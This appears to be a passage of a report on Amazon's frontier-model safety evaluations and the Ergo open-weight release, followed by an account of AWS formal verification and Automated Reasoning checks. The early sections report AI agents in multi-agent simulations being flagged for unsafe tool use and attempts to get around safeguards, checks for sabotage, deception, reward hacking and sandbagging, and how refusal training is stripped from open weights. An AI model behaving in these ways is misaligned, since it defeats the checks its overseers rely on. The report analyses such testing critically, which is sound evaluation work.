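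METR checked transcripts from six tasks and re-scored the submissions by hand. Every solution either didn't work or was materially worse than the reference solution. A model that struggles with single tasks like these can't replace the researchers who build frontier models, and METR thought better prompting or modest fine-tuning was unlikely to change this conclusion.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed on a complex goal. Another AI agent created the scenarios, and a panel of AI models scored the behaviour from clearly unsafe to clearly safe, checking for problems such as unsafe tool use and attempts to get around safeguards. The panel flagged 32.2 per cent of Nova Premier's agents for review, compared with 17.4 per cent of Nova Pro's. It raised at least one flag in 56 per cent of Nova Premier's scenarios and 33 per cent of Nova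 Pro's.

Amazon's explanation is that a more capable model engages in more complex interactions, which give the judges more to flag. This is plausible, but the figures are equally consistent with a model that is worse at respecting limits. Amazon adds that none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold. That is true but not very informative, because the thresholds describe what a model can do, while the judges scored whether it behaved safely. For example, an agent could ignore every constraint in the simulation and still be unable to automate AI research.

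METR read the simulation logs for early signs of sabotage, strategic deception and reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, and found none. Amazon also lists multi-agent tests among its methods for Nova 2 Lite, but Krishna and colleagues give no results from them, so readers can't tell whether the share of flagged agents kept rising.

### Capability tests with the safeguards on

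Amazon's framework distinguishes a maximal capability evaluation from a safeguards evaluation, which is useful because safeguards can hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but a filter blocks 99 out of 100 attempts to ask. Testers who leave the filter on will conclude that the model is almost harmless. If someone later steals the weights or finds a way past the filter, the model will still have that ability, and Amazon won't have measured it.

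Parts of the Nova Premier evaluation tested the model's capabilities and its safeguards together. METR noted that filters were active in the simulated research scenarios and recommended repeating some of the tests with safeguards disabled to rule out sandbagging. Filters also interrupted the hacking tests. In the Nemesys study, the model refused or deflected 42 of the 120 prompts, which left the experts little basis for grading its knowledge on those prompts.

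The problem matters little for AI R&D, because Nova Premier was so far below the threshold that it would almost certainly have stayed below it with the filters removed. It matters more for biology, where Nemesys had already found that the model's answers were accurate, but it was still unclear how much further the model could help someone get.

Amazon could argue with some force that the protected version of a closed model is the right one to test, since customers use no other. But the Nemesys results also count against the protections, because the model answered 44 questions it should have refused. Amazon's conclusion that Nova Premier was safe therefore depends mainly on the model's lack of ability, which these tests measured incompletely.

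### Nova 2 Lite and the larger study

Amazon said in the Nova Premier report that later rounds would become more rigorous, with larger sets of adversarial prompts, more grading by experts and isolated environments for running code. For Nova 2 Lite, Nemesys ran a much bigger study, with nearly 800 participants. The study concluded that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics.

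This is the clearest published case of a test changing what Amazon did. Amazon deserves credit for acting even though the threshold had not been reached, because the looser reading of the framework did not require it to. The framework has no lower threshold with milder consequences, but Amazon behaved as if it did.

The finding is hard to judge because Krishna and colleagues describe the study in a single paragraph. They don't report what the participants had to do, whether some worked without the model or how large the radiological improvement was. They also don't explain why a "meaningful" uplift fell short of the "material" uplift in Amazon's definition. One possible reason is that someone with a better plan would still be far from having a working device. They don't report any test of the strengthened filters either, which would have been a safeguards evaluation.

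Krishna and colleagues write that the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons confirm "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which suggests the participants used the model with its protections on. If so, the larger study had the same weakness as the tests of Nova Premier, and the low results may be due to the filters as much as to the model itself.

Nova 2 Lite also solved more hacking challenges than Nova Premier. Without guidance it solved four out of forty (10 per cent), up from one. Krishna and colleagues describe the improvement over earlier models as 7.5 per cent, but it is 7.5 percentage points, so the success rate quadrupled. The numbers are small and most of the gains came on easy challenges. Amazon's testers then connected the model to Hack The Box, a training service with realistic company networks, and tried it alone, with extra context and as an assistant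 to a person. They found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security.

METR again concluded that the model was below the AI R&D threshold. It said in its published statement that this was mainly a review of transcripts and benchmark scores supplied by Amazon. Amazon also gave METR information to help it rule out severe under-elicitation, which is when testers fail to draw out what a model can do, and to help it put an upper limit on how long Amazon could have been using the model internally before release. The information about internal use is welcome because the framework includes little on the subject.

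Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agree the model is safe for public release, which is more than this statement supports. METR gave an opinion on only one of the three thresholds. It did not assess weapons or hacking, and it did not endorse the release.

### What Amazon published for the rest of Nova 2

Customers could use Nova 2 Lite by 2 December 2025, the date of the release described in its service card, which explains the model's intended uses and limitations (AWS, 2025). METR's statement implies that Amazon had evaluated the model before deployment, as the framework requires, but outsiders could not read the results until the threshold report came out on 27 January 2026, about eight weeks later.

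Amazon described Nova 2 Pro, a stronger model than Nova 2 Lite, as its most intelligent reasoning model. It recommended the model for complex programming and long-range planning, where dangerous cyber and research abilities would be most likely to appear. No threshold report on Nova 2 Pro has been found. Amazon may not have broken its commitment, because it promised reports on later Nova models only when they became generally available. Nova 2 Pro was still in preview when The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* (2025) covered the launch, and Amazon wound down most of the family the following July. Still, some customers could use Nova 2 Pro while the public had threshold results only for Nova 2 Lite.

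Amazon also applies the Nova 2 Lite results to Nova Act, its service for agents that operate websites, because Nova Act runs on a customised version of that model. Krishna and colleagues call the evaluation "indicative" of the customised version. That inference is reasonable for the model's knowledge, of chemistry for example, but weaker for its behaviour, because Amazon customised it to take actions.

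Other documents describe broader safety work. Amazon writes in its technical report on Nova 2 that the models have built-in safety measures and guardrails. A case study by the software company Red Hat describes repeated safety testing of Nova models during development, using software from Chatterbox Labs. The collaboration extended to all four Nova 2 models. Such tests can catch problems early, when they are cheaper to fix, but they do not replace an assessment against the three thresholds.

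### Ergo and its licence

Ergo is a text-only model with 1.1 trillion parameters. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network handles each token, and this makes a very large model cheaper to run. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, each layer has 256 specialised components, called experts, and activates eight of them at a time, plus one that is always in use.

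Ergo's licence allows redistribution, but companies that sell access to AI models need a separate agreement if their corporate group earns more than $20 million a year, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026). Outsiders can test Ergo but can't inspect how it was trained, because Amazon has not released the training data or code.

ITWeb's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* reports that Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI models unit, said Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on tasks from Amazon's own businesses that Amazon had kept out of the training data. Ergo's results on public tests are more mixed. Mint lists three coding benchmarks on which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro does better, and on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Ergo scores 38 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46.6. In *Why Amazon isn't done with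 AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri says that Ergo keeps Amazon competitive but "doesn't leapfrog anyone".

Even so, the Nova models' results are not a safe guide to whether Ergo is below the thresholds. Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite tended to fail at hacking and research tasks because they couldn't complete long chains of steps or fix their own mistakes. Amazon designed Ergo to do both. ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Ergo explores a problem, verifies its work and stops when the task is done. The same skills would help an agent find and exploit a vulnerability. Ergo's knowledge of biology and chemistry is harder to guess.

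Coverage of the launch describes Ergo's speed, price and coding results but no evaluation for CBRN, cyber or AI R&D, and no model card containing one has turned up. Amazon may have tested Ergo without announcing the results, or posted them with the model's weights on Hugging Face. Amazon says in its framework that it will publish information about its evaluation when it launches a frontier model. Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, told ITPro that Ergo was "in the mix on the frontier", which would make it awkward for Amazon to argue that the framework doesn't apply.

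A report could still follow, as it did for Nova 2 Lite, but a delay is riskier when the weights are open. If outside experts had found a serious flaw in the Nova 2 Lite evaluation in January 2026, Amazon could have changed the filters or withdrawn the model. It could do neither for copies of Ergo, which anyone could have made on the first day.

### Safeguards that don't survive a download

When Nemesys found that Nova 2 Lite helped with planning radiological attacks, Amazon added filters and monitoring. If testers found the same problem in Ergo, Amazon could add the same protections for customers who use the model on Bedrock, but not for someone running a downloaded copy. A bank that hosts Ergo itself will probably add its own safeguards, but someone who downloads the model to plan an attack will not, and the acceptable use policy is unlikely to deter them.

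Refusal training is part of the model, so it comes with the download, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that removing it takes little expertise or money. They add that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Researchers are working on models that resist tampering and on ways to erase dangerous knowledge. Critics say these methods either weaken useful abilities or fail against people who try to get around them.

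Ergo is too large to run on a home computer, which provides some protection. The smallest of the three released versions needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Mint, and the full version needs 16 GPUs. But people can rent such chips by the hour, and because the licence allows redistribution, one skilled person could remove the refusals and share the result with many others. The hardware requirement will probably slow down amateurs more than a well-funded group.

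Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to test the worst version someone could make from it. It delayed the release for more safety testing, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and measured how dangerous the result was. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. This approach seems sensible to Özcan and colleagues, but they object that it compares each release with a baseline that keeps changing and that it had no outside oversight.

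Amazon could make a similar argument for Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already available and scores higher on several tests, so an attacker may gain little from also having Ergo. I find this fairly persuasive for hacking, where coding skill matters a lot, and less so for weapons, where nobody has published a comparison.

The argument would be stronger if Amazon had run an uplift study with three groups of beginners, one using a search engine, one using Kimi K3.1 Pro and one using a version of Ergo with its refusals removed.

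Amazon has a commercial reason to publish something of this kind. Anews reports that DeSantis told CNBC customers wanted American open-weight models partly because they were unsure about the security of foreign ones. A customer who wants independently evaluated safeguards for Chinese open-weight models, as the US-China commission advises, might reasonably ask for the same evidence about Ergo. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon plans to train larger models next.

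## Formal proof at Amazon Web Services before generative AI

Amazon's evaluations of its Nova models could test only a sample of the models' behavior. Nemesys tried 120 prompts on Nova Premier, and another prompt might have drawn a more dangerous answer. Since 2011, AWS engineers have avoided this limitation in some other software by using mathematical logic to rule out certain errors in every case. They first applied it to the designs of AWS services, and later to access policies and working code.

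### Specifications, proofs and solvers

Automated reasoning needs a specification, a precise formal statement of what a system must or must never do. "No request from outside the company's network can read a payroll file" becomes a specification once somebody defines "request", "outside" and "read" in symbols. "The payroll files should be secure" is too vague, because two people could disagree about whether a system meets it.

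A proof is a series of logical steps, each of which a computer can check, showing that a system meets its specification. A test only runs the system on chosen cases. For example, a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. A proof can cover them all at once because it relies on how the program adds.

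A proof covers every case that the model of the system describes. "Model" here means a mathematical description, not an AI model. If the description omits disk failures, the proof does not cover what happens when a disk fails.

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all be true at once. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and the theories are rules for particular kinds of data. A solver with a theory of text, for example, can determine that no file name has both "a" and "b" as its first character. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) lists text patterns, dates and internet addresses among the data that AWS's solvers handle.

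### One policy, two wordings

Suppose a company keeps its payroll files in S3, AWS's storage service, and wants to allow them to be read only from its own private network. Let *read* be true if a request is to read a file. Let *named* be true if the request includes the name of the private network it came from, and let *n* be that name. Requests sent over the public internet don't include such a name.

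The company's policy allows a request when this formula is true, where ∧ means "and":

*read* ∧ *named* ∧ *n* = "office"

A request comes from outside the company when ¬(*named* ∧ *n* = "office"), where ¬ means "not". To find out whether the policy could ever let an outsider read a file, we join the two formulas and give the result to the solver:

*read* ∧ *named* ∧ *n* = "office" ∧ ¬(*named* ∧ *n* = "office")

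The solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no values make the formula true. The last part of the formula contradicts the rest, regardless of who sends the request or which file they want. The solver finds this out without trying any requests, so it doesn't matter that there are endless possible requests.

Now suppose an engineer words the condition slightly differently: if a request names a network, the network must be the office's. With → for "if … then", the question for the solver becomes:

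*read* ∧ (*named* → *n* = "office") ∧ ¬(*named* ∧ *n* = "office")

This formula is satisfiable. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the solver can make *read* true and *named* false. Those values are a counterexample, meaning a request that breaks the rule. In this case, anyone on the public internet can read the payroll. A tester who tried the policy from the office and from another company's private network would not have found this flaw.

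AWS's policy language has conditions that work like this. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe a message queue that looks as if it accepts messages from only one source, but anyone can write to it because the condition applies only to requests that state a source.

### TLA+ and the design of large services

AWS first used formal methods on designs written in TLA+. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport created this language for describing what a system does and what must always be true of it. A program called a model checker works through every sequence of events that the description allows, including crashes and lost messages.

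The best-known result concerns DynamoDB, a database AWS launched in 2012, which keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), the model checker found a bug that could lose data after a particular run of failures and recoveries. The shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps. In S3, a team had designed and reviewed a fix for a known bug, and the model checker showed that the bug could still occur in another way.

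By 2015 seven teams at Amazon had used TLA+ on ten large systems. The engineers who reported these results were also promoting TLA+ inside the company, and they had no comparison group to support their claim that other methods would have missed the bugs it found. The DynamoDB case is still fairly convincing, because its designer had run long stress tests, simulated network failures and written informal proofs before using TLA+.

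These checks covered the design in a limited setting, for example with a small number of machines, and they assumed that the description included everything important about the real system. They did not cover the code, and when colleagues asked the engineers how they knew that the code matched the verified design, the engineers answered "we do not know".

AWS has since narrowed this gap. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes PObserve, a tool that compares the logs of running systems with a formal specification. It can reveal a mismatch only in behaviour that has occurred, so it is closer to testing than to proof. The specifications are in P, a language that AWS adopted because many engineers had struggled with TLA+. The 2015 account was more positive about TLA+, reporting that engineers got useful results within two or three weeks.

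Formal methods also made AWS's services faster, which helps explain why the company kept paying for the work. Engineers are reluctant to change a delicate protocol that works, but they can be bolder if they can check the change first. Brooker and Desai report that modelling the Aurora database helped AWS cut one operation from two network round trips to one and a half. AWS also proved the correctness of optimisations that made an encryption method up to 94 per cent faster on one of its chips.

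### Byron Cook's group and Zelkova

Byron Cook, a computer scientist at University College London, was known for Terminator, a tool for proving that programs eventually finish, and for his contributions to Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, according to High Scalability's *How do you explain the unreasonable effectiveness of cloud security?* Amazon approached him in 2014 to develop tools to prove that AWS's security was correct, so he started the AWS Automated Reasoning Group, according to a case study for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research. AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018) reports that the group had more than 20 members by October 2018.

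The group worked on AWS's own infrastructure and on tools that Cook (2018) described as helping customers "secure themselves". One of these, Zelkova, works like the payroll example but handles the full AWS policy language. It turns two policies into formulas and checks whether one ever allows a request that the other denies. A customer can write a rule such as "only our own network may read these files" as a second policy, and Zelkova will check whether the real policy allows anything that the rule denies.

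Backes and colleagues timed Zelkova on a million randomly chosen questions, and it answered 99 per cent of them within 160 milliseconds. AWS services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, for example to label customers' storage as public or not public. Zelkova returned "unknown" if the solver ran out of time or the policy contained something it couldn't translate. When a check failed, the early version showed users only the failure, without a counterexample.

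Zelkova's answers are proofs about policies, and they depend on the formulas meaning the same thing as the policies do when AWS enforces them. They also depend on the customer asking the right question. A later service, IAM Access Analyzer, makes this easier by listing who has access to a resource, using a method from *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*. No proof about a policy will stop a thief who uses an employee's password on the company's own network, because the policy is supposed to allow that request.

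### s2n, and proofs that run on every change

AWS wrote s2n to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between, for example, a browser and a website. Dodds writes in *Verifying Amazon's s2n Library* that s2n has about 6,000 lines of code. OpenSSL, the widely used alternative, has about 70,000 lines for TLS alone.

AWS hired Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, to prove parts of s2n correct. Galois began with cryptographic components, including HMAC, a method of detecting whether anyone has altered a message. It proved that the HMAC code computes the function defined in the published standard. According to *Proving Amazon's s2n Correct*, a cryptographer can therefore compare 3 lines of specification with the standard by eye instead of checking 103 lines of code. The proof assumes that the hash functions HMAC relies on are correct, and it covers only some message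 lengths.

Galois also proved that s2n performs the opening steps of a TLS connection in an order the internet standards allow. This work uncovered a bug, which the developers fixed. The proof assumes that a connection that follows the standards is secure.

A proof doesn't cover later changes to the code, so Galois made its proofs part of s2n's automatic checks. When a developer proposes a change, a server reruns the proofs alongside the ordinary tests, and the change can't be merged until they pass. Most changes don't require any work on the proofs, because the specification describes what the code must compute, not how. By 2018 the proofs had run 956 times and had needed only three manual updates. Writing the proofs had taken about three months for HMAC and eight for the opening steps of a connection.

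Dodds, Launchbury and Magill conclude in *Formal Methods at Scale* that "incorrect code cannot enter production", but this is true only of the parts with proofs and only of errors that the specifications rule out. A developer could also get a failing change through by weakening the specification, and human reviewers have to catch that mistake.

### Cedar

Cedar is a language software developers use to write policies about who may do what in an application. One policy might let users do anything with task lists they own, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. AWS introduced Cedar in 2023 and later applied it to AI agents.

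*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes AWS's two versions of the engine that reads these policies and decides on requests. Customers run the production version, which is about 15,700 lines of code in the programming language Rust. The other version is a 1,673-line model in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. AWS proved seven properties of the model, and the proofs take up another 5,714 lines. For example, the model denies a request if any "forbid" policy applies to it, allows one only if some "permit" policy applies, and makes the same decision whatever order it reads the policies in.

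AWS checks the Rust code against the model by generating millions of random policies and requests every day, running them through both and looking for disagreements. It did not prove that the Rust code has the properties proved for the model, because it considered the tools for verifying Rust too limited. The common description of Cedar's engine as formally verified therefore applies to the model, while the evidence that the code customers run matches the model comes from tests.

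Writing the proofs uncovered four bugs, and the random testing found 21 more. One of the four could make Cedar's policy checker run forever, and random inputs were very unlikely to trigger it. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the testing missed. In one, the Rust engine mishandled the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group. Such an error could give someone access they shouldn't have, even if every proof about the model is valid. The developers fixed all of these bugs.

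AWS went further with the engine that authorises requests to its services, which runs a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* (2025) describes how AWS spent four years rebuilding the engine in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and translating the result into Java. Customers relied on the old engine's decisions, so the new engine had to make the same ones. A proof could show that the new code met its specification, but not that the specification matched the old engine's behaviour. AWS therefore compared the new engine's behaviour with 10¹⁵ samples from real use before deploying it, equivalent to about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests a second.

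### Why proof worked for these systems

AWS succeeded with formal proof where it could write down exactly both the system and the property it wanted to prove. Programs and access policies are already written in formal languages, and HMAC has a published mathematical definition. A property such as "no outsider can read this file" can also be turned into a formula with little loss of meaning.

In some cases the engineers simplified the system so that they could reason about it. s2n leaves out some of the less secure features of TLS, which also makes it smaller. Cedar's designers restricted what the language can express. As a result, according to the paper *Cedar* (2024), its translation into formulas is sound, complete and decidable, which means that the analysis misses no violations, raises no false alarms, and a solver can in principle always reach an answer. A more expressive language might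 have been more convenient for developers but would have made these guarantees harder to achieve.

AWS had much less success with problems it couldn't describe exactly. For example, a brief slowdown can make customers' computers repeat their requests, and the extra requests can slow the service further until it is unusable, even though no component has a logical error. In 2015 AWS's engineers knew of no feasible way to model this. Ten years later, Brooker and Desai ranked such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages and said the tools for understanding them were still in their early stages. AWS mostly studies them with simulations, which produce estimates rather than proofs.

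### The appendix to the safety framework

The Frontier Model Safety Framework covers this work in an appendix on Amazon's existing security practices, alongside background checks and guarded data centres. Amazon writes that it proves critical components correct, such as encryption algorithms and authorisation systems, and that "any code update that fails to pass a proof is rejected". The appendix cites the work on s2n and the new authorisation engine but not TLA+ or Cedar, which is appropriate because the passage is about proving that the software itself is correct.

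These proofs protect the infrastructure around an AI model. If the code that controls access to Amazon's servers is correct, an outsider will find it harder to steal a model's weights or switch off its filters. That protection matters a lot for a closed model with a dangerous ability, but it doesn't help determine whether a model has one. The framework uses tests rather than proofs to determine that. The appendix has one sentence on applying automated reasoning to generative AI itself, with the stated aim of reducing hallucinations, which is ARc's purpose.

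Proving that a model is below a capability threshold is hard partly because of the model's size. Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, is far larger than a program of 6,000 lines. The other obstacle is that there is no exact description of the property to be proved, even though a model's parameters and the arithmetic that combines them describe the system exactly. Whether a model reaches Amazon's CBRN threshold depends on what non-experts could do in a laboratory after reading its answers. Even a narrower rule, such as never explaining how to make a nerve agent, would need a formula that separates every text that gives such an explanation from every text that doesn't.

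## How Automated Reasoning checks turn a policy and an answer into logic

A company's refund policy is easier to put into logic than a ban on explaining how to make a nerve agent, because the refund policy depends on a limited set of facts, such as the type of ticket and the time of purchase. Much of it already has the form "if this is true, the customer gets that". But both the policy and the chatbot's answers are in ordinary English, which a solver can't process.

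Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) use language models to turn the policy and the chatbot's answer into formulas, a process called autoformalization. An SMT solver then determines whether the answer follows from the policy. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how the service works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Nearly all of them, including Byron Cook, work at AWS.

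ARc has two components. The Policy Model Creator translates the policy into logic before any customer asks a question, and the Answer Verifier translates and checks each answer. Several earlier research systems translated the rules and the question together for each problem. Because ARc separates the two jobs, people can check the translated rules once and then use them for thousands of answers.

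### From a document to a policy model

The Policy Model Creator turns a document into a policy model, which consists of variables and the rules that connect them. An and colleagues use a park's admission policy as their example. The variable *isLowSeason* is true or false, and *feeAfterDiscount* is an amount of money. Each variable has a short English description. For example, *feeAfterDiscount* is described as the price after discounts but before tax.

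The rules are in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers in which the operator comes before the things it applies to. Low-season admission to the park costs 75 per cent of the regular fee, which becomes:

`(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`

Here "=>" means "if … then" and "*" means multiplication. The component builds the policy model as follows.

1. It splits the document into spans of text, because language models reason less reliably about long documents full of irrelevant material.
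2. A language model picks out the statements in each span that it can express in logic, and writes variables and rules for them. It can see what it has already written for that span, which helps it avoid duplicates.
3. If the result contains an error, such as malformed syntax, the component sends the faulty line and the reason it failed back to the language model, which tries again.
4. The component combines the spans. It represents each variable as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures roughly what a text means, and merges variables whose embeddings are similar. If two variables share a name but don't belong together, it renames them. It then updates the rules to match and drops exact duplicates.

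The merging matters because a rule in one part of a handbook often depends on a definition in another. If one span produces *tenureMonths* and another produces *monthsOfService*, the solver treats them as unrelated unless they are merged. But variables with different meanings must stay separate even if they sound similar, such as the time since purchase and the time until departure in a refund policy.

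An and colleagues ran the component on a 274-page document, and it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. A person would need about 49 hours to read the rules at two minutes each.

The rules can use only part of SMT-LIB. Variables may be whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values or choices from a fixed list, such as types of leave. The rules can't include quantifiers, the logical symbols for "for every" and "there is some", because An and colleagues think policies rarely need complicated uses of them. Variables can't hold free text either. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* advises customers to use ordinary code for tasks such as checking passwords, which involve examining characters rather than interpreting language.

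Rules may multiply one variable by another, such as a discount rate by a price. This lets them express more, but no method can settle every problem that involves products of whole-number variables. Unlike Cedar's policies, these rules are therefore not always solvable, even in principle. AWS warns that ARc may time out on difficult arithmetic.

### Checking the rules before using them

A language model can write a rule that is good logic but means something different from the policy, so ARc gives customers several ways to vet the policy model.

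A program called a linter reports unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules that have no variables in common. It doesn't compare the rules with the document, so someone has to inspect the rules, either in SMT-LIB or in English sentences that ARc builds from fixed templates. No language model writes these sentences, so they don't contain hallucinations. A reviewer can also type a correction in plain English, and a language model will edit the policy model to match.

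AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* describes another aid, the fidelity report. It links each rule to numbered statements in the document, so the person who wrote a leave policy can check the rules without learning logic. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. The scores are presumably a language model's judgement, because a solver can't compare a formula with an English sentence.

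Some mistakes are easier to find by testing. Suppose full-time employees become eligible for parental leave after more than 12 months, and the policy model has this rule:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

A rule that makes employees eligible after 12 months doesn't exclude employees who have worked for less time. In an example from AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, ARc therefore generates a scenario in which a full-time employee is eligible after three months. A person reading the policy in English would probably take "after 12 months" to mean "only after 12 months".

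When a customer marks a generated scenario as impossible and explains why, ARc proposes a change to the rules. These scenarios come directly from the policy model, without translation from English, so any error in them must come from the rules.

Customers can also write a question, an answer and the verdict they expect, then run this test through the whole system. If the test fails, either the rules or the translation could be wrong. For example, a language model might translate "2 years" as *tenureMonths* = 2. The usual fix is to improve the variable's description, here by adding that years must be converted to months. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

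### From an answer to premises and a conclusion

The Answer Verifier breaks a question and answer into claims, each with premises *P* and a conclusion *C*. For example, in the answer "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park," the premise is that *totalAdmissionFund* is at least 50, and the conclusion is *isEntryAllowed*. In a conversation, the premises often come from the user's question and the conclusion from the chatbot's reply, but the language models assign these roles.

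Three language models translate the same text independently, because any one of them could misread it. ARc then uses the solver to compare their translations and gives each pair of *P* and *C* a confidence score. The score is the share of translations *T* that meet both of these conditions:

- *T* ⊨ (*P* ⇒ *C*)
- *T* ⊭ ¬*P*

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true too. The symbol ⊭ means "does not entail", and ⇒ means "if … then". As in the payroll example, an "if … then" statement with a false "if" part is true. Without the condition on ¬*P*, a translation that contradicted the premises would therefore count as supporting the claim.

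If all three models produce the claim that a visitor can't enter the park, that claim scores 3/3. If two models produce that claim and the third produces the claim that she can enter, the claims score 2/3 and 1/3. ARc requires 3/3 by default, so it would give neither of those two claims a verdict.

Translations can differ and still support the same claim. Suppose two models translate an answer as "a full-time employee with 18 months' service is eligible", and a third leaves out "full-time". The third translation also supports the narrower claim, because if every employee with 18 months' service is eligible, then full-time ones are too. The narrower claim therefore scores 3/3, and the broader one scores 1/3. ARc would check the narrower claim and report the broader one as ambiguous.

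Customers can change the threshold, but three translations allow only a few different scores. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 have the same effect because both require all three models to agree. A threshold of 0.5 requires two to agree.

LINC, an earlier research system, also used several translations, but it generated them all with one model and took a majority vote on the solver's verdicts. ARc compares the formulas, so it can detect differences between translations even if they would lead to the same verdict. Using different models should also make it less likely that all the translations contain the same mistake, though three models can still misread the text in the same way.

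### The seven findings

Once it has a translation, ARc checks each claim against the policy model, *M*, and returns the first of the following seven findings that applies.

| Finding | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | Text or translation exceeds the size limits | ARc can't process the input |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | The language models disagree about the meaning |
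| NoTranslations | No translation into the policy's variables | The text is off-topic, or the policy model lacks a variable |
| Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P* | The premises contradict the policy model |
| Invalid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ ¬*C* | The conclusion must be false |
| Valid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C* | The conclusion must be true |
| Satisfiable | *M* ∧ *P* ⊭ *C* and *M* ∧ *P* ⊭ ¬*C* | The conclusion could be true or false |

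A solver can test whether a claim is Valid in the same way as in the payroll example. It looks for values that make *M*, *P* and ¬*C* all true, and if there are none, *C* has to be true. To test whether the claim is Invalid, it looks for values that make *M*, *P* and *C* all true, and if there are none, *C* has to be false. If both searches find values, the claim is Satisfiable.

ARc has to rule out Impossible before it can return Valid or Invalid. If *M* and *P* contradict each other, no values make both true, so both searches fail and the claim would be both Valid and Invalid. The contradiction may come from the user, who might claim to work both full-time and part-time, or from the policy model, where a general rule in one part of a refund policy can conflict with an exception in another.

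A claim is Valid only if the policy and the premises leave no possibility that it is false. A claim that is consistent with the policy but could still be false is Satisfiable, even if it is true in most cases.

### A senior with $35.40

The park charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get a 40 per cent discount, but anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also pay up to half of the admission with credits, which cost 60 cents each, come in batches of five and are worth $1 each at the gate. Using any credits caps the discount at 25 per cent. A 10 per cent tax applies to the "final expense".

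A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can visit in the low season, and it answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough." Her money is enough if she buys 15 credits, although the obvious calculation gives the same answer as the chatbot.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
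| Amount covered by credits | $0 | $15 |
| Amount left to pay in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Price of the credits | $0 | $9 |
| Total expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total expense after tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

She is 35 cents short without credits and has about 6 cents to spare with them. No other number of credits works. Five or ten would cost her more than buying none, because she would lose part of the discount. Twenty would cover more than half of the $38.125 admission.

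All three language models translated the question and answer in the same way, so the confidence was 1:

- *P*: `(and (= ageClass SENIOR) isLowSeason (= totalAdmissionFund 35.4))`
- *C*: `(not isEntryAllowed)`

The premises don't specify whether she buys credits, so the solver is free to try both. It found one scenario with three batches of credits, in which she gets in, and another without credits, in which she doesn't. The chatbot's answer is therefore Satisfiable and not Valid. (The feedback printed by An and colleagues is slightly confusing here, because it gives the final fee as $38.125 before tax in one scenario and $35.75 after tax in the other.)

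An and colleagues also had two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, evaluate the answer directly, and both labeled it valid. They calculated $35.75 correctly but rejected the credits on the grounds that the discount would be smaller, without calculating the cost. A newer model might well do the extra calculation, but the solver doesn't depend on guessing which options are worth trying.

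The verdict still depends on how ARc translates the policy, because the solver can't check whether the translation matches what the park intended. An and colleagues apply the tax to the $32.125 the visitor spends. If the park meant to tax the $38.125 admission instead, the visit would cost $35.9375 with credits and the chatbot's "No" would be Valid.

### What the solver guarantees

The term "automated reasoning" covers only some of ARc's steps. Language models carry out several of the others.

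| Step | What carries it out |
|---|---|
| Writing variables and rules | A language model |
| Repairing malformed rules | Ordinary software finds the error, and a language model fixes it |
| Merging variables | A fixed procedure, using embeddings from a trained model |
| Linting and generating scenarios | Ordinary software and the solver |
| Displaying rules in English | Fixed templates |
| Translating a question and answer | Three language models |
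| Scoring confidence | The solver |
| Checking a claim against the policy model | The solver |
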